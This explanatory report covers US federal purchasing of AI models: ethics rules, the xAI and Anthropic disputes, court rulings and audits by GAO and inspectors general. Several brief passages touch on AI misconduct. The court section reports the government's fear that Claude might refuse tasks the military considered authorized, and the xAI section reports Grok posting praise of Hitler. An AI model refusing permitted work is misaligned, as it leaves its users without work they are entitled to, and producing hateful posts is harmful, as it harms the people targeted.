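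A company can also have a conflict of interest if it sees rivals' secrets while working for the government, helps write the requirements for something it hopes to sell, or has to evaluate its own products. Under a FAR contract, the contracting officer has to look for these organizational conflicts of interest and reduce them. The 2025 agreements provide for developers to forecast the risks of their own future models for the Defense Department, which creates a conflict of this sort. But an OTA limits such conflicts only if the two sides wrote limits into the agreement.

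Section 208 of title 18 makes it a crime for an executive-branch employee to take part "personally and substantially" in a contract or other particular matter that affects the employee's own finances. The ban also covers matters that affect the finances of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer or a company offering the employee a job. A recommendation can count as taking part. A willful violation can bring up to five years in prison. The law exempts the president and vice president, and an agency can waive the ban in writing if it considers the interest too small to affect the employee's work.

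Special government employees are people an agency takes on for no more than 130 days in a year. Section 208 covers them, but they can keep outside jobs and salaries, and their financial disclosures are often confidential, so the public may not know what they own.

| Rule | Special government employees | OTAs |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of impartiality | Covered | The FAR's version doesn't apply, but the ethics rules bind the officials |
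| Section 208 | Covered, with easier waivers for members of advisory committees | Covered |
| The FAR's ban on contracts with companies that government employees own | Covered if the contract arises from their government work, they could influence the award or another conflict exists | Not covered |
| Organizational conflicts of interest | Not affected, since the rule concerns companies | Covered only if the agreement says so |

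### xAI and the 2025 defense awards

xAI was the surprising choice among the four companies that received awards with $200 million ceilings. Musk, who controls it, had spent more than $250 million helping to elect President Trump. He then led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, as a special government employee until the end of May 2025. On July 8, six days before the Defense Department announced xAI's award, the company's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI apologized and blamed a change to Grok's instructions.

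Glenn Parham, who had worked on generative AI at the office that made the awards, told NBC News that nobody there had discussed xAI before Parham left in March 2025. In September, Senator Warren wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department had chosen xAI and whether Musk's access to government data had given him an improper advantage. The department later agreed to run Grok on its classified cloud (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, 2026). Warren wrote again in March 2026 to question Grok's safeguards.

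The department told NBC that several frontier models had produced questionable answers and that the July posts were no reason to exclude xAI. It also had a plausible reason to include the company, since it wanted to try models from several American developers and Grok 4, released that week, scored near the top of many benchmarks.

The timing of the award supports both Musk's defenders and his critics. He had left the government about six weeks earlier, and in early June he and Trump had fallen out so badly that the president threatened to cancel contracts with Musk's companies. The dispute makes favoritism seem less likely, although the selection may have started earlier. The FAR's ban on contracts with employees' companies would not have applied, because Musk was no longer an employee and the agreement was an OTA.

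Section 208 could apply to the months when Musk held a government post. Reuters reported in May 2025 that DOGE staff were using Grok to analyze government data and had encouraged officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use it. The department denied that DOGE had pushed employees to use any particular tool. Prosecutors might have a case if Musk personally took part in a decision to pay xAI, but no public document shows that he did.

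Parham's account shows only that xAI entered the process late, as far as one well-placed employee knew. The source-selection file should contain the date of xAI's proposal, the evaluators' opinions of it and their reasons for rejecting other companies. Most of the suspicion would disappear if xAI applied on time and the evaluators preferred it to the losing companies, but the suspicion would be much stronger if a senior official added xAI after they had finished. Messages between DOGE and the awarding office before May 30 would help show whether Musk was involved. The Defense Department does not appear to have published any of these records.

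### Grok's return to the GSA schedule

The evidence of outside pressure at GSA is stronger. Wired reported in August 2025 that GSA had planned to announce xAI alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but dropped xAI after Grok's antisemitic posts. Later that month, Wired published an email in which Josh Gruenbaum told colleagues that the White House wanted Grok back on the schedule as soon as possible, and asked someone to contact Carahsoft. xAI's products soon appeared on Carahsoft's contract, and GSA announced the 42-cent offer on September 25.

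The email shows that the White House intervened, but not why. It may have wanted to help Musk, or it may have wanted agencies to have another model. The schedule is open to all responsible sellers, and xAI's terms were much like those of its competitors, so its return didn't take a contract from anyone. The speed isn't very suspicious either, because GSA announced Claude's addition to the schedule on August 5 and its one-dollar price only a week later.

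A fairer question is whether GSA skipped a check it would otherwise have made. A coalition including the consumer group Public Citizen asked OMB to keep Grok out of agencies, arguing that it failed the administration's own requirement that AI be truthful and neutral. GSA said the offer gave agencies more choice, and Musk publicly thanked the president for it.

GSA could settle much of this by releasing the White House's original request, GSA's reasons for dropping xAI and the results of any tests it ran before reversing that decision. If the tests came after the email and Grok did reasonably well, the reversal would look hurried but defensible.

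### Executives and investors in government posts

On June 13, 2025, the Army Reserve swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. The four were to advise the Army part-time, about 120 hours a year, while keeping their jobs. The Defense Department announced its agreement with OpenAI three days later.

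That sequence is weak evidence of influence, though it looks bad. The department must have negotiated the agreement before Weil was sworn in, and the office that signed it is not part of the Army. The Army said safeguards would keep the four away from work that could benefit their companies.

Advice that stops short of recommending a supplier is a harder problem. Suppose a reservist from an AI company tells the Army that every headquarters needs a general-purpose assistant, and the Army then writes a requirement that only three or four companies can meet. The reservist has helped create a market for their employer without recommending any company. Whether section 208 covers that advice depends on how specific it was. The officers' written recusals and a list of their assignments would show whether the Army's safeguards worked.

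David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee. He kept many investments, and the White House gave him a conflict-of-interest waiver that let him work on AI policy. The New York Times counted 449 companies with ties to AI among the 708 technology investments it examined in November 2025. Sacks rejected the newspaper's account and said he had followed the ethics rules.

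A valid waiver is a defense under section 208, so holding the investments was not itself a crime. No public evidence shows that Sacks chose a supplier for an agency. But policies such as the preference for commercial products can help a whole industry without naming a company. Outsiders would need to compare a dated list of his holdings with the decisions he worked on to judge the waiver.

These cases differ from that of an official who has left industry for good. Greg Barbaccia, for example, worked at Palantir before he became federal chief information officer. A new official generally must avoid matters involving a former employer for a year, but after that the government may benefit from someone who knows how the sellers think.

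### The health department's award to Anthropic

Tillipman criticized HHS's October 2026 plan to buy Claude without competition, telling FedScoop that wanting to avoid the trouble of switching is "not a normal justification". Critics haven't accused any official of having a stake in Anthropic.

HHS's argument that it needed its existing Claude deployment to continue would apply to almost any incumbent vendor. If continuity alone were a sufficient reason, an agency that had bought one product would never have to open the next purchase to competition.

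HHS's own files may weaken its case. On March 2, 2026, after the president told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, HHS instructed employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in Anthropic's favor by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, includes the instruction. If employees followed it, HHS has had a list of substitutes since spring. The list might show that ChatGPT and Gemini could do nearly all the work, or that a few teams had built software that worked only with Claude, which would justify a smaller award for those teams.

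HHS would also have to explain its timing. It gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025 and knew that the $1 price was temporary, so it had more than ten months to arrange a competition. The ban and the lawsuits partly excuse HHS because they took up some of that time.

The legal answer may depend on which contract HHS uses. For a new contract, the traditional FAR lets the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard stay with a supplier of "highly specialized services" if switching would cause unacceptable delay or duplicate substantial costs. That exception doesn't cover services that HHS buys, and drafting and summarizing are not highly specialized.

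The traditional rules for schedule orders are looser. An agency can limit an order to one seller if the work is a logical follow-on to an earlier, properly placed order. An agency might place a one-dollar order without comparing sellers, then cite it to justify a much larger order without competition. GSA could close this gap as it moves the ordering rules into its own regulation, for example by not allowing orders below the micro-purchase threshold to justify a follow-on.

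GSA's new Claude offer on October 27 also weakened the continuity argument. HHS could order discounted tokens under it without a break in service when the old offer ended on October 31, but would still need a reason not to consider other companies for a large order.

Political favoritism seems unlikely, since HHS had cut off Claude only seven months before the award. Relations had improved by September, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). But no public evidence connects this improvement to the award, which poor planning explains well enough.

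The justification, the market research and any competing offers would show whether HHS seriously considered other vendors. It would also be worth reading any objection from HHS's advocate for competition, an acquisition policy executive whose job includes challenging purchases like this one.

### How the government shut Anthropic out

Anthropic's exclusion began with a contract negotiation. In fall 2025, the Defense Department wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, the department would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.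 These threats were inconsistent, since they treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

The president's ban on February 27 reached beyond the dispute over weapons and surveillance. It covered every federal agency, including those with no interest in either use. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". GSA said it was rejecting attempts to "politicize" national security work, and the Treasury and other agencies stopped using Claude within days.

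One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company estimated that a lasting ban would cost it 50% to 100% of its defense-related revenue and billions of dollars in total revenue in 2026.

OpenAI announced its own classified agreement hours after the ban. OpenAI said it disagreed with the designation and hoped Anthropic would accept similar terms, Bloomberg reported. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a leaked memo that the department disfavored the company partly because it hadn't supported Trump. No public record proves that, and a dispute over contract terms could by itself explain the break.

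The department's treatment of OpenAI and Anthropic is hard to reconcile. Tillipman pointed out that OpenAI's contract allowed any lawful use, but OpenAI kept control of the cloud deployment and safety systems. In practice, that control might restrict the military more than the terms Anthropic had asked for.

### Two laws and two rulings

On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, which is why it has both won and lost.

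| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Defense Department | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose actions count as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

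In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin had already paused the ban and the first designation in March. In August, Lin ruled that both were illegal retaliation for speech, and that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The only evidence against the company was a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it couldn't reach a model once the department had installed it, the government stopped relying on Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

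The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here". Lin took this as a sign that the security argument was a pretext. The department also conceded that it had made procedural errors, and the record didn't show that it had considered any milder measure, which the law requires it to do.

Lin also ruled against GSA and seven other civilian agencies for cutting off Anthropic on the president's instructions. HHS and four others won on that claim because the record didn't show that their actions were final. Anthropic lost its separate argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

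The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California protected Anthropic's right to be considered for contracts, but did not order anyone to buy Claude. Lin noted that the department could choose whichever AI vendor it liked. If Hegseth had simply switched suppliers, as Amodei had offered to help him do, Anthropic would probably have had a much weaker case.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, thought Lin gave too little weight to the military's need for certainty. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he argued that a supplier creates real operational risk if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product.

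The D.C. Circuit was closer to that view. In April it declined to suspend the second designation, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

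The judges disagreed about the word "manipulate". Section 4713 covers the risk that someone will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read the last phrase as covering any skillful control of the product, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts by hostile people. She warned that the majority's reading makes a company a risk if it is willing to enforce a contract term that the department finds unreasonable.

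CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) says the ruling could let the government use a law against foreign espionage to coerce suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade group, is not neutral, because it supported Anthropic in court. But its concern is reasonable, because almost every software license restricts use, and a vendor that states its restrictions is not hiding anything from the buyer.

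### What Anthropic can sell now

Anthropic can sell to civilian agencies again. GSA restored its earlier arrangements with the company in April and signed the new OneGov deal in October, a month after the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The Defense Department can still remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work, but it can't stop them from using Claude for unrelated business. The government conceded in court that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering them to stop such use.

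The status of Anthropic's defense agreement is still unclear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the department canceled its contracts with the company, but the government argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The agreement's modification history would show whether it was canceled.

Unlike in the xAI cases, the main documents are already public, because the government filed its entire record for the first designation in open court. They support Lin's finding that the department acted partly because of Anthropic's public statements. The remaining questions are mostly legal. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court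 had not decided on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant it. Morse noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

The answer matters to civilian buyers too, because any agency head can use section 4713. If the September ruling stands, an agency that dislikes a developer's usage policy could try to exclude the developer as a supply chain risk. The developer could still claim retaliation, but only in the D.C. Circuit, which rejected Anthropic's retaliation claim.

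## What GAO and inspectors general have found

No auditor appears to have published a review of a one-dollar AI order or of the Defense Department's four frontier AI agreements. GAO's April 2026 study of AI purchases comes closest, but the contracts in its sample end six months before the first one-dollar offer. Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within and report to Congress, have examined chatbots that clinicians use and the prices on the GSA schedule. Both subjects are relevant to the newer deals, because agencies make most of those purchases through the schedule and then give the products to large numbers of staff.

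### GAO's 13 purchases

GAO worked on its study, GAO-26-107859, from October 2024 to April 2026. Its auditors analyzed 44 contracts and agreements that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and GSA signed between September 2018 and February 2025. They found the civilian ones mainly in agencies' public inventories of AI uses, and the defense ones in a classified list of more than 200 activities. They also interviewed officials at the Commerce Department.

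GAO warned that its findings can't be generalized to all federal AI purchases. Only four of the 13 purchases it reviewed involve generative AI: USAi, an Air Force chatbot called NIPRGPT, a GSA chatbot for building maintenance and the tool that helped communities write disaster plans for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). GAO looked only briefly at the OneGov offers and the $200 million agreements, and mostly described what GSA and the Defense Department had announced. GAO thought it was too soon to tell which buying routes work best.

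Agencies can acquire AI without meaning to. When GSA was buying software to track repairs to its buildings, the vendor added a chatbot that GSA hadn't asked for. Agencies can get new features quickly this way, but GAO warned that a contract without AI terms raises the risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", a gradual loss of reliability. An agency that accepts a free assistant in its office software takes the same risk.

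### Six common problems

GAO grouped officials' complaints into six areas: experts, data rights, time frames, requirements, testing and cost. It reported that all five agencies had all six problems. This agreement is a little less striking because GAO first selected the complaints that most of the agencies had raised and then checked them with the rest.

VA lacked experts for its Automated Decision Support program, which uses AI to help assess veterans' benefit claims. Officials said they struggled to write criteria for choosing a vendor. Officials working on a DHS tool that detects unusual network activity also had trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity specialists, which delayed their purchasing work. An agency that takes a one-dollar offer can skip vendor selection, but it still needs experts to judge whether the product works.

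FEMA used AI to find damaged buildings in aerial images after disasters, but it hadn't obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract. As a result, it couldn't share the model's output with federal and state partners that also needed it. A chatbot is less likely to cause this problem because developers' standard terms usually let customers share the answers.

Officials from the Army's Project Linchpin said the traditional time frame of five years of development followed by maintenance doesn't fit AI. By February 2026, FEMA had retired both the damage model and the planning tool that it had bought through an existing contract to save time. GAO didn't say why, so the retirements don't prove that either purchase was a mistake.

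The best example of vague requirements is Maven, a program at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that finds potential targets in imagery for people to assess. The Defense Department wanted the technology as quickly as possible, so it first funded Maven without well-defined requirements. Because the contracts lacked clear requirements, officials couldn't hold vendors to the weekly deliverables they needed. They are now adding performance measures before they award follow-on contracts. The four frontier AI agreements also started with broad aims, so the department could face the same problem if it moves to production without defining what the models must do.

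Maven's managers also tested products sensibly, giving fairly small contracts to several vendors and comparing the results before committing to larger purchases. The dollar offers make the licenses for such a comparison almost free.

The Army wanted AI to improve targeting on the XM-30, a new infantry combat vehicle. It received proposals with license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the whole fleet. Two years of these fees would have exceeded the combined $800 million ceiling of the four frontier AI agreements. The Army rejected the proposals and is looking for cheaper ways to license the software. It could refuse because it had asked about yearly fees before it depended on the product.

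### Four recommendations and two missed or unconfirmed dates

GAO's main criticism was that agencies didn't record what they learned. VA had tried an AI tool called SoKat that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses. VA retired the tool in January 2023, before fully deploying it, because the improvement over existing tools didn't justify the cost. Stopping was reasonable, but officials didn't record any lessons, even though VA has several other AI purchases aimed at preventing suicide.

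FEMA's damage model did not reliably distinguish types of dwellings, and officials expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor about these limitations but kept no record of what they said. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months, so staff elsewhere could have used the same contract without knowing about the limitations.

GAO recommended that each of the four agencies require officials to systematically collect lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and submit them to GSA's shared library. All four agreed. In their replies to GAO, DHS promised to update its AI purchasing guide by July 31, 2026, and VA set a target of August 1 for its policies. The Defense Department and GSA gave no dates, though GSA said it had a plan.

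In mid-July, GAO still listed all four recommendations as open. There appears to be no later public update showing whether DHS or VA met its deadline. GAO changes a recommendation's status only after confirming what the agency has done, so an agency may finish the work well before the public can tell.

Officials at every agency told GAO that they had been working out on their own how to buy AI. The recommendations are modest, and a library of lessons wouldn't stop a bad purchase by itself, but it could help agencies learn from each other. For example, if HHS recorded how long it took to move staff off Claude in March 2026, other agencies could use the figure when they negotiate renewals.

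### VA's chatbots in clinical use

VA lets its staff use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, published on June 11, 2026, examined how clinicians use them. The reviewers read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, and interviewed leaders of VA's health and technology offices.

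VA had no way to measure how much clinicians used the tools, so the reviewers examined an app where employees shared their prompts. Of the 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summaries.

VA hadn't classified either chat tool as high-impact AI, so it didn't apply the testing and monitoring that OMB requires for that category. Its leaders compared the tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for the results. VA OIG said the comparison was flawed because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chatbot writes new text, such as an entry in a patient's medical record.

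VA classified another product, Ambient AI Scribe, as high-impact. The scribe listens to appointments and drafts notes, and many of the shared prompts had the chatbots do similar work. VA could reasonably have argued that the chatbots weren't high-impact because a doctor who carefully checks a draft note is still making the decision, but it would have trouble explaining why only the scribe needed safeguards.

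The review has much less evidence about harm. It cites a published study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a 1.5% rate of hallucinations, or invented material presented as fact. The researchers considered 44% of these hallucinations major because they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information. These figures don't show how often VA's tools make such mistakes or how often its clinicians catch them.

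The reviewers searched VA's patient safety system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. That is poor evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and VA couldn't tell which medical records AI had helped write. The patient safety center had asked in 2025 to add a category, but the Defense Department agency that shares the system hadn't decided.

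| VA OIG's recommendation | VA's reply | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Define which clinical uses are allowed, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks | Agreed in principle; planned guidance on testing, monitoring and penalties for misuse | April 2027 |
| Consider applying the safeguards for high-impact tools to the chatbots | Agreed; planned quality checks before and during clinical use | April 2027 |
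| Add AI risks to patient safety programs and train staff to report problems | Agreed; had begun work on training and the reporting system | April 2027 |

The inspector general had already warned VA of the risk in January 2026, in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. VA then gave the patient safety center a seat on the committee that assesses AI. But the April 2027 targets fall 15 months after the warning, and clinicians can keep using the chatbots in the meantime. Any department that gives its whole workforce a general-purpose chatbot could have the same problem.

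### Gaps at Homeland Security and Defense

The DHS inspector general reviewed how DHS governs AI across the department. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that the inspector general praised DHS for appointing a chief AI officer and setting up working groups, but identified 20 areas for improvement. According to HSToday, DHS hadn't fully carried out its AI strategy, and one of the main recommendations was to evaluate and update it.

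The inspector general also found that DHS failed to track some of the data it needed to report its AI uses and had no formal process for checking what it reported, according to Biometric Update. Gaps in this reporting also affect outside auditors, because GAO used public inventories to choose its civilian cases and could easily miss a chatbot that an office never reported.

The Defense Department doesn't have to publish an inventory. In 2023, GAO recommended that the department and the three military departments write guidance on buying AI, and the Defense Department agreed. In June 2022, it had already planned a toolkit with standard contract language and evaluation criteria. GAO noted in its newer study that the toolkit was still under development in September 2025. By then the department had signed all four frontier AI agreements.

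The CDAO, which made those awards, has had one relevant review. DoD OIG (2024) assessed how well the office developed AI policy and acquired AI products, but it came out in November 2024, seven months before OpenAI's agreement. DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced that the inspector general began checking on June 29, 2026, on recommendations still open from that review and four others. One of the others is a classified evaluation of Maven from February 2026.

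The follow-up could show whether the department fixed known weaknesses in how it buys AI, but its stated aim doesn't include reviewing the frontier agreements, their prices or the choice of companies. The department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), so anyone looking for later audits of those awards will also need to search for the new name.

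### Prices on the GSA schedule

An agency that orders from the schedule doesn't have to decide separately whether the listed price is fair and reasonable, because GSA has already done so. In an audit issued on February 12, 2026, GSA's inspector general questioned how well this works. The audit covered four high-demand product categories and purchases from April 2023 to March 2024, according to iQuasar's *OIG Audit Highlights Price Gaps in GSA MAS Program*.

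For some frequently bought products, the highest price exceeded the lowest by more than 1,000%, according to GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026). The auditors blamed contracting officers who didn't examine prices properly, pricing policies that GSA wasn't using and sellers that submitted inaccurate data. Some of the gaps may therefore reflect catalog errors rather than differences in what agencies paid.

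| GSA OIG's recommendation | GSA's reply |
|---|---|
| Resume a program-wide effort to find and reduce price differences | Agreed |
| Strengthen procedures for correcting inaccurate data in pricing tools | Disagreed |
| Make sure both sides approve a contract change before the catalog changes | Partly agreed |
| Give contracting officers better guidance on checking samples from large catalogs | Agreed |
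| Tell agencies to judge prices for themselves | Disagreed |
| Tighten control of temporary price reductions | Agreed |

GSA had some reason to reject the advice about separate judgments, because the schedule would lose much of its speed if every agency had to repeat GSA's work. But GSA's position on data looks weaker after a second audit in August, which found that inconsistent manufacturer names and part numbers hindered price comparisons (Jamison, 2026, *GSA Watchdog Flags FAS Product Data Gaps Affecting Price Systems*).

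Neither audit was about frontier AI, and token prices are easier to compare than the prices of many products because developers publish their list prices. Judging whether a list price is reasonable is harder, and GSA's approval is little help because GSA approved ChatGPT at both $191 per user and $1 per agency.

Since the start of fiscal year 2026, GSA has required all schedule contractors to report data on each sale. The data could eventually show how many agencies placed one-dollar orders, including orders too small for the public contract database. However, FedScoop's *GSA's newly expanded acquisition data reporting program is riddled with 'shortcomings'* reports that, according to the inspector general, GSA had tested the program for nearly a decade and "never made it functional."

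The inspector general can also audit a contract before GSA awards or extends it. Between October 2025 and March 2026, three such audits of schedule contracts identified $242 million in potential savings and recoveries, nearly a third of the contracts' $745 million in projected sales. These were among the office's most significant cases, so they aren't typical, but they suggest that auditing a large reseller's contract could be well worth the cost.

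### A planned audit of OneGov

GSA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2026 Audit Plan*, from September 2025, included a review of OneGov's software program. This is the audit most relevant to the dollar deals, but it may not have started. The auditors planned to examine whether GSA had set measurable targets and whether it "accurately calculates reported savings estimates". Their review could test GSA's claim that its AI agreements saved about $1.4 billion.

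As of November 10, 2026, GSA OIG's *Audit Reports* listed no completed review of OneGov. The plan is a forecast that the office can change, and no public document confirms that the audit is under way.

GSA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) has questioned the agency's savings figures before. In 2023 it found that GSA lacked evidence for the savings it claimed from software that automates routine office tasks. The OIG published a follow-up on GSA's corrective plan in June 2026.

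Auditors of OneGov could also use information that outsiders can't get. OpenAI's second deal requires the company to give GSA data on use and savings. The law gives inspectors general access to their agencies' records, with limited exceptions, as DHS OIG explained to Congress. Auditors could therefore compare what agencies used with what they had planned to buy. But an audit limited to the planned questions wouldn't show whether the models gave accurate answers or whether agencies had become locked in.

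### Changes at the oversight offices

GSA's auditors have more to oversee because the president gave the agency more of the government's purchasing. At the same time, GSA cut staff widely before it had effective reorganization plans, according to GSA OIG. Its *Assessment of GSA's Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists the reorganization first. The inspector general's office had 234 employees in March 2026 to cover federal buildings as well as purchasing. It planned about 15 pre-award audits of schedule contracts in fiscal year 2026, while GSA has thousands of contracts. The deputy inspector general, Robert Erickson, signed the office's spring report, which suggests that it had no permanent inspector general.

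In April 2026, GAO also had an acting head, who was asking Congress for a larger budget, according to MeriTalk. The same month, FedScoop reported that the White House wanted to shrink the DHS inspector general's office. Cuts could make it harder for the office to check whether DHS has fixed the problems with its AI inventory.

Some VA employees accused the president's choice for inspector general of "watering down" oversight, according to Government Executive. The chatbot review doesn't fit that accusation well, because it plainly criticized VA's leaders and rejected their comparison of chatbots to search engines. But one report can't settle the matter, and a better test will be whether the inspector general's office checks in April 2027 that VA has introduced the safeguards it promised.
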